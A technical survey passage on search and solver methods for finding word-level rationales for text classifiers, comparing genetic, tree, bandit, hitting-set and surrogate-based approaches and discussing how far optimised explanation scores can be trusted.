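A genetic algorithm keeps a population of masks, makes altered copies of the better ones and discards the worse ones. Hase and colleagues mention that Du and Xu proposed a genetic search for explanations at about the same time. More recently, in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) search for tokens to delete from a prompt that contains worked examples. Their search also runs over masks of zeros and ones, but its goal is to make a language model more accurate on a whole task rather than to explain a single prediction.

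The population begins as copies of the complete prompt. In each round, the algorithm picks good prompts, copies them and deletes one to four random tokens from each copy. It selects the next round's population only from these new copies, which prevents a prompt that scores well early from taking over. The number of remaining tokens is not fixed, and a token deleted from a prompt never reappears in that prompt's descendants.

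They also tried hill climbing, which deletes one token at a time and, in its simplest form, accepts only improvements. Trying the tokens in a different order led to different prompts with very different accuracy, a sign of many local optima. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 66.7% with one complete prompt, 77.3% after hill climbing that always made the best available deletion, and 86.5% after the genetic search. On SST-2, where the complete prompt already scored 95.9%, the genetic search gained only 0.3 points.

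Random search did worse than the genetic search when each tested 1,000 prompts, and its relative success rate approached zero as the prompt grew longer. Hase and colleagues found the same dependence on length, so the pattern isn't specific to BERT or to their objective. Neither study tested whether a genetic search would beat parallel local search on rationales.

Tree search is another way to explore subsets. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Interpreting Stress in Natural Language* (Swanson, Hsu and Suzgun, 2022) uses it to explain why a classifier judges that the writer of a Reddit post is stressed. The root of the tree is the complete post. Each branch either removes a token from the end of a phrase or splits the phrase in two by removing a token from its middle. When few enough tokens remain, the algorithm computes a reward and passes it back up the path, so later rounds explore promising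 branches more often.

A selection may contain up to three phrases of at least five tokens each, together covering 20% to 50% of the post. These rules exclude most subsets and make the selection easier to read than scattered words. The reward averages the stress predictions for the individual phrases and adds or subtracts a term for a second classifier's uncertainty about the post's topic. The search can therefore target reasons specific to a topic, such as relationships, or more general ones.

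On 166 posts, the strongest classifier gave an average stress score of 0.878 to the complete text, 0.830 to the phrases in topic-specific explanations, and 0.430 to those in general explanations. Asking for general phrases that hide the topic therefore removed much of the evidence. Swanson and colleagues did not compare the tree search with random or greedy search, so it is unclear how much the tree contributes. The reward also scores each phrase separately, so it does not capture any effect of phrases on one another.

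All these methods can optimise almost any score, because they need only its value for a complete candidate. Zhou and Shah suggest simulated annealing over word orders for metrics that their own beam search can't handle, but leave it for later work.

### Sentences instead of words in language models

Each forward pass takes more compute with large language models, and recent work reduces the number of units to search over. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) look for the sentences in a supplied document that most influenced a model's answer. They score each subset of sentences by the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens when the model receives only that subset. They allow only 20 to 60 model calls per answer.

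Their method assumes that each sentence adds a fixed amount to this value, and it keeps an estimate of each amount and its uncertainty. Before each call, it randomly draws a plausible amount for every sentence. It gives the model all the sentences whose drawn amount is positive, then updates the estimates with the result. Sentences that look useful or might be useful appear in more tests. The final ranking follows the estimated amounts, so the method chooses subsets adaptively but outputs salience scores.

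With 40 calls on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, removing the three highest-ranked sentences lowered the average log-probability by 0.676 for this method, 0.614 for SHAP and 0.591 for ContextCite, a regression method similar to LIME. On news summaries it tied with SHAP (0.840 against 0.843). SHAP narrowed the gap on HotpotQA as the number of calls rose, so choosing subsets adaptively helps most when very few calls are available. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP may be the better choice when calls are plentiful.

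*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences and tests at most 1,000 altered versions of each. Grouping words into sentences makes the search as small as it is for an SNLI text. At that size, keeping the best of 1,000 random sets would be hard to beat. Pan and colleagues use a much weaker random baseline, which puts the sentences in a random order without testing any subsets. Their results don't show whether the adaptive method would beat a random search that used the same 40 calls.

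## Exact solutions from solvers

None of the fast searches described so far guarantees the best possible rationale for a long text. A solver, a program that finds the provably best solution to a problem written as constraints, can sometimes do so without trying every subset of words. Researchers have used solvers in two ways. The first is to prove that a set of words is the smallest that guarantees the classifier's label, but this has worked only on very small networks so far. The second is to find the best set of words for a surrogate, a simpler function fitted to the classifier's outputs. This can handle texts of several hundred words, but the proof applies only to the surrogate.

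### Contrastive reasons and hitting sets

A sufficient reason is a set of words that guarantees the label no matter what replaces the other words. A contrastive reason is a set of words whose replacement can change the label while the rest of the text stays the same. Suppose a classifier is given "Fresh, funny, never dull" and predicts positive exactly when "never", "dull", and at least one of "fresh" and "funny" are in place.

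| Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|
| {fresh, never, dull} | {never} |
| {funny, never, dull} | {dull} |
| | {fresh, funny} |

Changing "never" to "always" flips the prediction. Changing "fresh" doesn't, because "funny" is still there, so a contrastive reason has to include both.

Each set on the left shares a word with every set on the right. A set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection is called a hitting set, and the sufficient reasons are exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive reasons. The proof has two halves:

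- Suppose S misses some contrastive reason. All the words in that reason are then free to change, and changing them can flip the label, so S is not sufficient.
- Suppose S is not sufficient. Then some replacement of the words outside S flips the label. The words that changed form a contrastive reason, and S contains none of them.

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) derived this result from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on fault diagnosis. They call minimal sufficient reasons "abductive explanations". The relation also holds in reverse, so the minimal contrastive reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient ones.

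The smallest sufficient reason is therefore the smallest hitting set. Finding it is NP-hard, because the special case where every contrastive reason has two words is the vertex cover problem from an earlier section. However, *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) points out that modern solvers can find the smallest hitting set in practice, often faster than searching for the smallest explanation directly.

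### The hitting-set loop

A text can have an enormous number of contrastive reasons, but it is seldom necessary to list them all. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use a loop that collects them as it needs them:

1. Start with an empty collection of contrastive reasons.
2. Find a smallest set of words that hits everything in the collection.
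3. Use a verifier, a program that reasons about the whole network, to look for a replacement of the other words that changes the label.
4. If there is none, return the set. Otherwise add the words that changed to the collection and go back to step 2.

On "Fresh, funny, never dull", the loop might run like this:

| Round | Words kept | Counterexample | Added to the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Stale, grim, always dull | {fresh, funny, never} |
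| 2 | fresh | Fresh, funny, never good | {dull} |
| 3 | fresh, dull | Fresh, funny, always dull | {never} |
| 4 | never, dull | Stale, grim, never dull | {fresh, funny} |
| 5 | fresh, never, dull | none exists | |

The four counterexamples rule out all 11 sets of fewer than three words. In general, any sufficient reason must hit everything in the collection, so it can't be smaller than the current candidate. A candidate that passes is therefore a smallest sufficient reason. If the loop runs out of time with a six-word candidate, we still know that every sufficient reason has at least six words.

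In the worst case, the loop takes exponentially many rounds. Ignatiev and colleagues also describe a method that tries to free each word in turn and needs only one verifier call per word. It guarantees a minimal set, meaning that no word can be dropped from it, but a smaller set may exist.

Verification is the difficult step. In many networks, each hidden unit computes max(0, x), so it is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs x. Once the state of every unit is known, the network's output is a linear function of its input. Ignatiev and colleagues represent each unit's state with a yes-or-no variable and write the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then looks for an allowed input with a different label, or proves that there is none.

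The loop can't use the value function v from earlier sections unchanged. It requires that adding a word to a sufficient reason never breaks the guarantee, which can fail when hidden words have one fixed replacement. In the earlier example "Fun, never dull", with a threshold of 0.80, "fun" passes alone but "fun never" fails. If the loop tested "fun never", it would add {dull} to its collection and then consider only sets containing "dull", so it would never find the one-word answer "fun".

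### Proofs for short reviews and tweets

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues applied this approach to sentiment classifiers in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021). If any word can replace any other, the smallest sufficient reason is usually the whole text, so they limited the replacements. They allowed either every vector within a distance ε of the word's own vector, or every vector in the smallest box that contains the k nearest word vectors.

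For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest sufficient reason was already the entire text when only small changes were allowed (ε = 0.1).

The box is easier to interpret, but it changes what the proof means. It contains vectors that belong to no word, so the verifier may reject a set because of an input that nobody could type. The word vectors are also trained on the sentiment task, which places words of similar sentiment close together. Keeping the label when "superb" becomes "excellent" is a much weaker test than keeping it when "superb" is removed. A rationale may therefore be short because the replacements for the words it leaves out still support the prediction.

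The networks had three to six layers and at most 20,000 parameters, compared with about 110 million for the standard version of BERT. They represented each word as a vector of five numbers and took inputs of 10 to 100 words from film reviews and Twitter.

The plain loop often failed to finish. La Malfa and colleagues sped it up with sparse attacks, which search randomly for counterexamples that flip the label by changing very few words. These rule out more candidates, because every later candidate must include at least one of the changed words. A counterexample that changes only "dull" rules out every candidate without "dull", while one that changes all four words rules out only the empty set.

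They also tried a branch-and-bound algorithm. It looks for the largest set of words that can safely vary, and abandons a line of search once it can't beat the best set found so far. Neither algorithm was always faster, as these examples with ε of 0.05 or 0.1 show:

| Text | Plain loop | Loop with sparse attacks | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| insanely hilarious! | 88 s | 9 s | 48 s |
| this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected | 115 s | 10 s | 0.4 s |
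| so your entire day was spent doing chores… | over 2 hours | 25 minutes | 0.4 s |
| I just seen ur tweetz plz write bak… | over 2 hours | 2.7 minutes | 15.5 minutes |

Running time rises steeply with the range of allowed replacements. La Malfa and colleagues report each time with a spread almost as large as the time itself, which suggests that the figures are midpoints between the shortest and longest times. If so, branch and bound took at most 16 seconds at ε = 0.01 but up to 85 minutes at ε = 0.1.

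### What the proved rationales revealed

One of the classifiers labelled "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" negative, and the smallest sufficient reason included "not". La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the network treats "not" as a negative word rather than as a reversal of "dreadful". That is plausible, but the proof establishes only that the words are sufficient for the label, not how the network uses them.

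They also looked for bias by forbidding certain words in the rationale. For a review of *Austin Powers in Goldmember* and another that mentions Salma Hayek, every sufficient reason included a proper name. By duality, this happens exactly when the names together form a contrastive reason, so a single verifier call that lets only the names vary can check for it.

Whether the result counts as bias depends on the replacement words. For the Hayek review, the box covered the 375 words nearest to each name. Some of these could be opinion words, and replacing a name with "dreadful" should affect the prediction.

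Anchors, the method from the previous section, looks for words that nearly guarantee the label. On film reviews, its rationales for the fully connected networks kept the label in 99.6% of random replacements on average, but only 12.5% of the rationales kept it under every replacement in the box. For convolutional networks, the figures were 99.5% and 0%. Anchors was not designed to give this stronger guarantee, as La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the failures may come from vectors that match no word. The researchers can repair a failed rationale by keeping its words and adding the fewest others needed to make it sufficient.

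### Progress on transformers

Transformers such as BERT are harder to verify because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compute upper and lower bounds on each product and carry them through the network. If the label stays the same for every value within the bounds, it stays the same in the real network. They tested the method on transformers with up to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT.

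For each text, they looked for the largest change to one word's vector that provably leaves the label unchanged. On film reviews, their more precise method averaged 16 minutes for the six-layer model and nearly five minutes for TinyBERT. The older method took 11 and 4 seconds respectively, but on some texts the more precise method could certify a change up to 3.6 times as large.

This is real progress, but a rationale requires a much harder proof. When the loop tests a three-word candidate from a 20-word review, the other 17 words can all change at once, which makes the bounds far looser. The loop may also need dozens of these proofs for a single text.

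Loose bounds can also keep a verifier of this kind from proving that a valid explanation is sufficient, even though it finds no counterexample, as *FAME* (2026) explains. If the loop discards a candidate for that reason, the set it eventually returns is still sufficient but may not be the smallest.

Researchers have settled for narrower claims about larger language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) modifies a model of GPT-2's size but verifies only a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts.

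### Surrogates with word interactions

The alternative is to replace the classifier with a function that a solver can handle easily. LIME's weighted sum is one such function, but it can't represent the effect of words that matter only in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words individually treat "never" and "fails" as positive, but hiding only "never" turns the prediction negative, so the positive meaning depends on the two words together.

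SPEX fits a sum with terms for groups of words as well as single words. A text of 400 words has 79,800 pairs and over 10 million triples, which is too many to include. Kang and colleagues rely on the observation that only a few groups have a large effect.

Each term in the fitted sum is a Fourier term, which changes sign whenever one of its words switches between visible and hidden. Fourier terms limit the impact of small errors in the outputs. The more familiar "and" effects, which count only when every word in a group is visible, can amplify those errors. A formula converts the estimated Fourier terms into "and" effects.

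SPEX chooses its masks to find the important groups. Each batch of masks adds many coefficients together, but few are large, so a total often includes just one large coefficient. Shifting the masks flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern that depends on the words in its group. SPEX identifies the group by decoding this pattern with an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from noisy signals.

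It needs roughly 3,840 × log₂ n masks with its standard settings, or about 31,000 forward passes for a 256-word review and 35,000 for a 512-word one.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce this cost by using a further regularity. When a large group matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, over 80% of the groups obtained by dropping one member from an important group were also important. Gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, are good at learning this structure. ProxySPEX works as follows:

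1. Hide random selections of words and record the classifier's outputs.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict the output from the mask.
3. Convert the trees into a sum of Fourier terms and keep the largest. About 200 are usually enough.
4. Optionally, refit the remaining coefficients to the recorded outputs.

The number of masks is α × n × log₂ n, with α between 2 and 8. For reviews of 256 to 512 words, α = 8 requires 16,384 to 36,864 forward passes. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX can match SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the passes.

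### An integer program with one interaction

"Not bad, decent music", the example on which forward selection failed, is small enough to work through completely. Let x₁ to x₄ be 1 if "not", "bad", "decent" and "music" are visible and 0 if they are hidden. This surrogate has one interaction and comes within 0.07 of every confidence given earlier for this text:

v̂ = 0.50 − 0.45x₂ + 0.12x₃ + 0.02x₄ + 0.80x₁x₂

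A linear program cannot contain the product x₁x₂, so a new variable y takes its place. To find the two words whose removal lowers the surrogate most, a solver chooses the two that stay visible:

minimise 0.50 − 0.45x₂ + 0.12x₃ + 0.02x₄ + 0.80y

subject to

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 2

y ≤ x₁, y ≤ x₂, y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − 1

every variable is 0 or 1

The constraints on y make it 1 when both words are visible and 0 otherwise. The solution leaves "bad" and "music" visible, with a value of 0.07, so the rationale is "not" and "decent". This pair is also the most comprehensive for the real classifier. Replacing "minimise" with "maximise" gives the most sufficient pair, "not bad".

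Other interactions work the same way. A group of three words, for example, needs a variable that is at most each of its x values and at least their sum minus 2. To remove r words from a text of n words, the first constraint sets the total to n − r.

Butler and colleagues look for the largest change in either direction, so they must solve for both the minimum and the maximum, whereas comprehensiveness requires only the minimum.

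Including pair effects, which ordered search ignores, makes this optimisation intractable in the worst case. With a few hundred terms, however, the solver took negligible time compared with running the language model and fitting the trees.

### What a linear surrogate misses

Without interactions, the surrogate is v̂ = b + the sum of aᵢxᵢ, the same form as the earlier additive classifier. The integer program therefore reduces to sorting the words by weight, and the r words with the largest weights are the best r to remove and also the best r to keep.

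The linear function that best fits the surrogate above across all 16 subsets is

0.30 + 0.40x₁ − 0.05x₂ + 0.12x₃ + 0.02x₄.

The linear fit's top two words are "not" and "decent", whichever objective we choose. This is correct for comprehensiveness but poor for sufficiency, because the real classifier's confidence is only 0.55 on "not, decent" and 0.85 on "not bad". The fit splits the credit for the interaction equally between "not" and "bad", and the negative effect of "bad" on its own cancels the share given to "bad".

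On real data, Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with the LASSO, a linear regression that sets most weights to zero. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX explained about 15 to 25% more of the variation in the real model's outputs on new random masks. Removing the words it selected also changed the model's output over 20% more than removing the LASSO's choices did. The sentiment test used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 20 reviews of 256 to 512 words.

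### How far the surrogate's optimum can be trusted

If the surrogate's score is within δ of the classifier's on every set of the chosen size, the surrogate's best set scores within 2δ of the true optimum. In the four-word example, δ is at most 0.07, so the loss could be no more than 0.14. For a long review, δ is unknown. The average error over random masks does not bound the error at the set the solver selects, and the solver tends to select sets that the surrogate scores too high.

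The random masks also differ in size from those needed to test a short rationale. In a 400-word review, a mask that hides each word with probability one half hides about 200 words, with a standard deviation of 10. Testing a ten-word rationale means hiding either those 10 words or the other 390, and both counts are 19 standard deviations from the average. The gain over the LASSO is reassuring because Butler and colleagues measured it by removing the selected words from the real input, but they did not run the corresponding test for sufficiency.

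A developer can reduce the risk with little extra computation by using the solver to find the best 100 sets instead of one, excluding each solution before searching for the next, and then running the classifier on all of them. This keeps the advantage of ordered search, where the final choice is based on the classifier's output, while also accounting for interactions.

ProxySPEX has not yet been compared with direct search on text. Its largest setting uses 16 to 37 times the 1,000 passes that Hase and colleagues gave parallel local search. Butler and colleagues did compare ProxySPEX with random search on another problem, choosing which attention heads (components of a language model's attention layers) to keep. The heads ProxySPEX selected gave higher accuracy on new questions than the best of 5,000 random selections.

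| | Hitting-set loop with a verifier | Integer program over a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| What it optimises | The smallest set that keeps the label under every allowed replacement | The set of a chosen size with the best surrogate value |
| What the proof covers | The real classifier | The surrogate only |
| Access required | The network's weights | Outputs on masked texts |
| Scale shown on sentiment | 20,000 parameters, 100 words | DistilBERT, 512 words |
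| How it fails | It runs out of time or returns most of the text | It returns a poor set without any warning |

The surrogate method's failure is harder to notice because the solver still reports an optimal solution when the surrogate is inaccurate. SPEX can fail when many interactions matter, and in simulations ProxySPEX did badly when a large group mattered but its smaller parts did not. Checking the surrogate's accuracy on new masks is therefore essential.

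### Classifiers built as sums of interactions

The gap between surrogate and classifier disappears if the classifier is a sum of small parts. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study models that add up the outputs of many small networks, each using only a few features. They prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is still as hard as for general networks, even when no part uses more than a fixed number of features. The difficulty comes from features that appear in several parts and link the parts to each other.

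An exact method exists when the parts fall into small groups that share no features. For each group, a verifier bounds how far the score can fall when a given selection of the group's features varies. A set of kept features is sufficient exactly when the largest possible falls, added across all groups, do not exceed the original score's distance from the decision threshold. An integer program then finds the smallest sufficient set, and the verifier tightens its bounds until the answer is certain.

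Refaeli and colleagues tested this on nine tabular datasets, such as credit records, allowing only small changes to the features. On German credit data, the smallest sufficient reasons contained 31% of the features on average and took 3.6 minutes to find. Removing features one at a time in a fixed order left 66% of the features and took 51 minutes.

They did not test text, where requiring small, separate groups would be restrictive. If "not" can interact with every adjective in a review, all those words belong to one group. A developer would have to build the classifier without most of these interactions, and the method would not help explain a BERT classifier already in use.

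## Whether a better score means a better explanation

Given enough forward passes, direct search finds rationales that score better than those from salience methods. Zhou and Shah argue that these rationales should also explain the classifier better, which a higher score doesn't establish by itself. They say an explanation solves a metric for a text if no other explanation scores higher. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure how good an explanation is, the explanation that solves them is the best one.

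The argument is valid, but its premise can be disputed. A metric can separate good explanations from bad ones in everyday comparisons and still fail at the extreme scores that a search is designed to find. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. A rationale found by search might score well by exploiting one metric's formula or odd reactions in the classifier, or it might miss words that the classifier plainly uses. Zhou and Shah tested all three possibilities with the rankings from their beam search on film-review sentences.

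### Other metrics and shuffled rankings

If the rankings suited only the metric that the search optimised, they should do badly on other metrics. The table gives the results on three others.

| Method | Predictions that flip when the top word goes (higher is better) | Share of words removed before a flip (lower is better) | Rank correlation with single-word drops (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
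| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 |
| Occlusion | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| Gradient size | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 |
| Random order | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 |

Beam search came first on one metric and third on the other two, so it had not overfitted badly to its target. But solving one metric does not guarantee doing well even on a similar one. Occlusion solves the metrics in the first and last columns by construction, because both depend only on single-word drops, yet it does worse than LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients on the closely related metric in the middle column.

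A fourth metric adds words to a blank text, from least to most important, and measures how steadily confidence rises. Random rankings scored best, with a correlation of 0.599 against 0.423 for beam search. Zhou and Shah convincingly attribute this to a flaw in the metric. A good ranking puts words that oppose the prediction at the bottom, so these words enter first and confidence falls before it rises. A better ranking makes this initial fall larger, which lowers the score.

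They also checked whether the search had relied on accidents, such as a word that matters only in one particular half-deleted sentence. They added random noise to each word's rank and recomputed the metrics, which they expected to collapse if the high ranks depended on such accidents. Noise with a standard deviation of four places swaps neighbouring words about 43% of the time. Comprehensiveness fell slightly faster for beam search than for the other methods, but beam search still scored highest.

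All these tests use the classifier's output on sentences with missing words. If the classifier reacts erratically to broken sentences in general, every metric is affected and shuffling won't reveal it. Another check avoids this problem by comparing each word's importance with human ratings of how positive or negative the word is. Beam search's importance scores agreed with those ratings better than any other method's except LIME's. This is reassuring if the classifier relies on sentiment words, which is likely but not certain.

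### Planted evidence

A harder test is to plant the evidence. Zhou and Shah gave each review a random label, so that its original wording predicted nothing. They then altered the text to match the label and trained a classifier on the result. They used three kinds of alteration:

- A short addition puts one word at the start or end, such as "awful" for one label and "brilliant" for the other.
- A long addition puts a sentence there, such as "A total waste of time." or "I like this movie."
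- A replacement changes small words throughout the text. For example, "a", "an" and "the" all become "a" under one label and "the" under the other. About 27% of the words change.

They altered the texts of either both classes or only one. If a text contains w planted words, precision is the share of those words ranked in the top w.

| Method | Short, both classes | Long, one class | Long, both classes | Replacement, one class | Replacement, both classes |
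|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Gradient size | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Random order | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Beam search finds single planted words every time. It does best when only one class receives a sentence, but worse than LIME, occlusion and even gradient size when both classes receive one. On replacements, it finds little more than half of the planted words.

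Zhou and Shah attribute the failures to a mismatch between the metric and the planted rule. When only one class receives a planted sentence, deleting it leaves an ordinary review, which the classifier has learned to put in the other class, so its confidence drops sharply and the search finds the sentence. When both classes receive one, deleting it leaves a text that belongs to neither class, and training did not determine the classifier's output for such texts.

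The test may also penalise faithful rankings. A classifier can recognise "A total waste of time." from "waste" alone, and a faithful ranking would then leave out the other planted words because the classifier didn't use them. The same problem arises when words are replaced, since a 19-word sentence contains about five altered words and any one of them could reveal the label.

Planted evidence has an advantage over sufficiency and comprehensiveness because a search has no access to the answers and so can't optimise the score directly. When a search can optimise the score directly, a high score may mean very little. Zhou and Shah point out that for any explanation method, one can define a metric that rewards closeness to that method's output, and the method will then automatically score best, so a high score is convincing only to the extent that the metric is justified.

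### Subsets that look meaningless to people

Some evidence supports the worry that a search will exploit the classifier. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied backward elimination to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the 5% of pixels that elimination removed last and blanked out the rest, which left scattered dots. Four people classified 100 of these images and were right 19.2% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. People score about 94% on complete photographs.

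Neural networks had no such trouble. These are the results for an image network called ResNet18:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete photographs | Complete photographs | 95.2% |
| Complete photographs | The 5% of pixels that the search kept | 94.8% |
| Complete photographs | A random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| The 5% of pixels that the search kept | The 5% of pixels that the search kept | 95.0% |
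| A random 5% of pixels | A random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

The three networks tested had slightly higher confidence on average even with 95% of the photograph removed. Their average sufficiency, the equivalent measure for text, was between −0.035 and −0.012. Feng and others had reported similar behaviour in language-processing models in 2018. A model's prediction can stay the same when only a few words remain, even if those words make no sense to a reader.

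The search may have merely exploited arbitrary outputs on out-of-distribution images, as it can with partly hidden texts. A test by Carter and colleagues supports this reading. When they gave the pixels selected for one ResNet18 to another that differed only in its random initialization, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%.

The search may instead correctly describe a classifier that relies on patterns people can't see. Carter and colleagues favour this view, mainly because a new network trained on only the selected pixels classified 95% of new images correctly. Pixels selected with one type of network also worked for training another type. They conclude that a faithful explanation of such a network should look like nonsense, and that methods designed to match human expectations would hide the problem.

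The retraining result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the choice of pixels can itself reveal the class. Suppose the first network's quirks lead the search to keep pixels near the bottom for ships and near the top for birds. A new network could then predict the class from the positions of the visible pixels without using their colours. Training a network on the positions alone would show how much of the accuracy comes from this. The same problem arises when a text classifier is retrained on searched rationales.

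Evidence also suggests that the small subsets matter in ordinary use. Misclassified photographs had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about them. When Carter and colleagues hid a random 20% of the pixels in training and testing, which is much like counterfactual training, the subsets grew. ResNet18 lost one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary photographs but gained five on photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions. So the original subsets were probably small partly because the networks had not been trained to handle missing pixels, and their reactions to missing pixels seem to have reduced accuracy on corrupted photographs too.

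The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because these pixels are enough for this network under both. That doesn't show that the network relied on them when it had the whole photograph, since whatever drives its response to a fragment may play no part in its response to the complete image. For text, a developer can test for reliance by hiding the odd-looking words from the complete text, which leaves most of the input natural. A large drop in confidence is evidence that the classifier relied on those words, but a small drop is harder to interpret because other words may provide the same information.

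### Many rationales with the same score

A search usually returns one rationale, but many may share the best score. Suppose a review contains 12 words of praise and the classifier reaches full confidence when any three of them are visible. Then 220 three-word rationales tie for the best sufficiency score, and two chosen at random share no words 38% of the time.

When rationales tie, the search can return one that hides a fault in the classifier. The newsgroup classifier discussed earlier had learned to associate the word "Posting" with atheism. If "Posting" and "atheists" each gave a confidence of 0.95 alone, a search for a one-word rationale might return "atheists". That rationale would be correct and optimal, but it wouldn't show the developer that the classifier also relied on "Posting".

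In the experiments on photographs, the pixels selected for one network clustered along the bottom edge, and Carter and colleagues traced the pattern to the way their program broke ties. A second search algorithm selected different pixels that were also sufficient. A reader who saw only one of these results might have concluded that the network relies on a particular part of the picture.

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, show how large the number of alternatives can become, even for a classifier that people regard as easy to interpret. They count only minimal sufficient reasons. They construct a tree with n inputs and only 2n + 1 nodes for which one prediction has 2^((n − 1)/2) sufficient reasons of the smallest possible size. (Their proposition prints the exponent as √(n − 1), but the proof gives (n − 1)/2.)

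The construction pairs words that provide the same evidence. With 21 words, there are ten pairs and one extra word. A reason must contain the extra word and at least one word from each pair, so a tree with 43 nodes gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest reasons of 11 words each. With 41 words, there are more than a million.

Trees trained on real data also have many sufficient reasons for a single prediction. One picture of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664, and two that Audemard and colleagues display differ in many pixels. On Spambase, a collection of emails described mainly by word frequencies, the median number of sufficient reasons for a prediction was 15,712. Counting only those of the smallest size reduced the median to 4, though one email still had 384.

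Audemard and colleagues summarise all the reasons instead of choosing one. They list the inputs that appear in every reason and those that appear in at least one, and compute the share of reasons that contain each input. For Spambase, a median of 9 inputs appeared in every reason and 68 in at least one. A user can rely on the 9, but the search could have left out many of the others by breaking a tie differently.

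There were far fewer minimal contrastive reasons, with a median of 50 for Spambase. An algorithm can list all of them for a tree in polynomial time. This doesn't work for neural networks, but a developer can approximate the summary by running a local search from many starting points and keeping every rationale that scores within, say, 0.01 of the best. The developer can then report how often each word occurs in these rationales. Words that occur in nearly all of them deserve more trust than words that occur in one.

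### Comparing scores between classifiers

Scores are also hard to interpret because the best attainable value depends on the classifier. Edin and colleagues measured this on 339 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, each at most 12 words long. For each classifier and review, they tried every order of hiding the words and recorded the highest and lowest average drop in confidence. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible score for the RoBERTa classifier but far below it for the BERT classifier.

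They propose to rescale each score between its limits:

normalised score = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

(The formula in the paper's main text subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, but the paper's algorithm subtracts the lower one.) If the lower limit were 0 for both classifiers, a raw score of 0.25 would become 0.83 for the first and 0.31 for the second.

Edin and colleagues tested the effect of normalising by ranking twelve classifiers and eight scoring methods before and after it. The table gives the Kendall correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means half the pairs have swapped.

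| Dataset | Classifiers, comprehensiveness | Classifiers, sufficiency | Scoring methods, comprehensiveness | Scoring methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising mostly preserves the order of scoring methods for a given classifier but can change the order of classifiers considerably. On AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, more than a third of the pairs of classifiers swapped places when comprehensiveness was normalised. The twelve classifiers are split across three tasks, so each ranking is short and the exact correlations are uncertain. Even so, raw scores can be used to compare methods on one classifier, but comparing classifiers requires normalised scores.

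Trying every order is impossible for longer texts, so Edin and colleagues estimate the limits with the beam search of Zhou and Shah, run once for the maximum and once for the minimum. They double the beam width until the limits stop changing. A width of 5 was enough for every dataset except AG News, which needed 1,000. For a typical AG News text of 37 words, the wider beam raises the maximum number of forward passes per limit from about 3,500 to about 700,000. Text length can't be the reason, since Yelp reviews are longer. Edin and colleagues suspect that some groups of words in news stories affect the prediction only when they are removed together, and a narrow search misses such groups.

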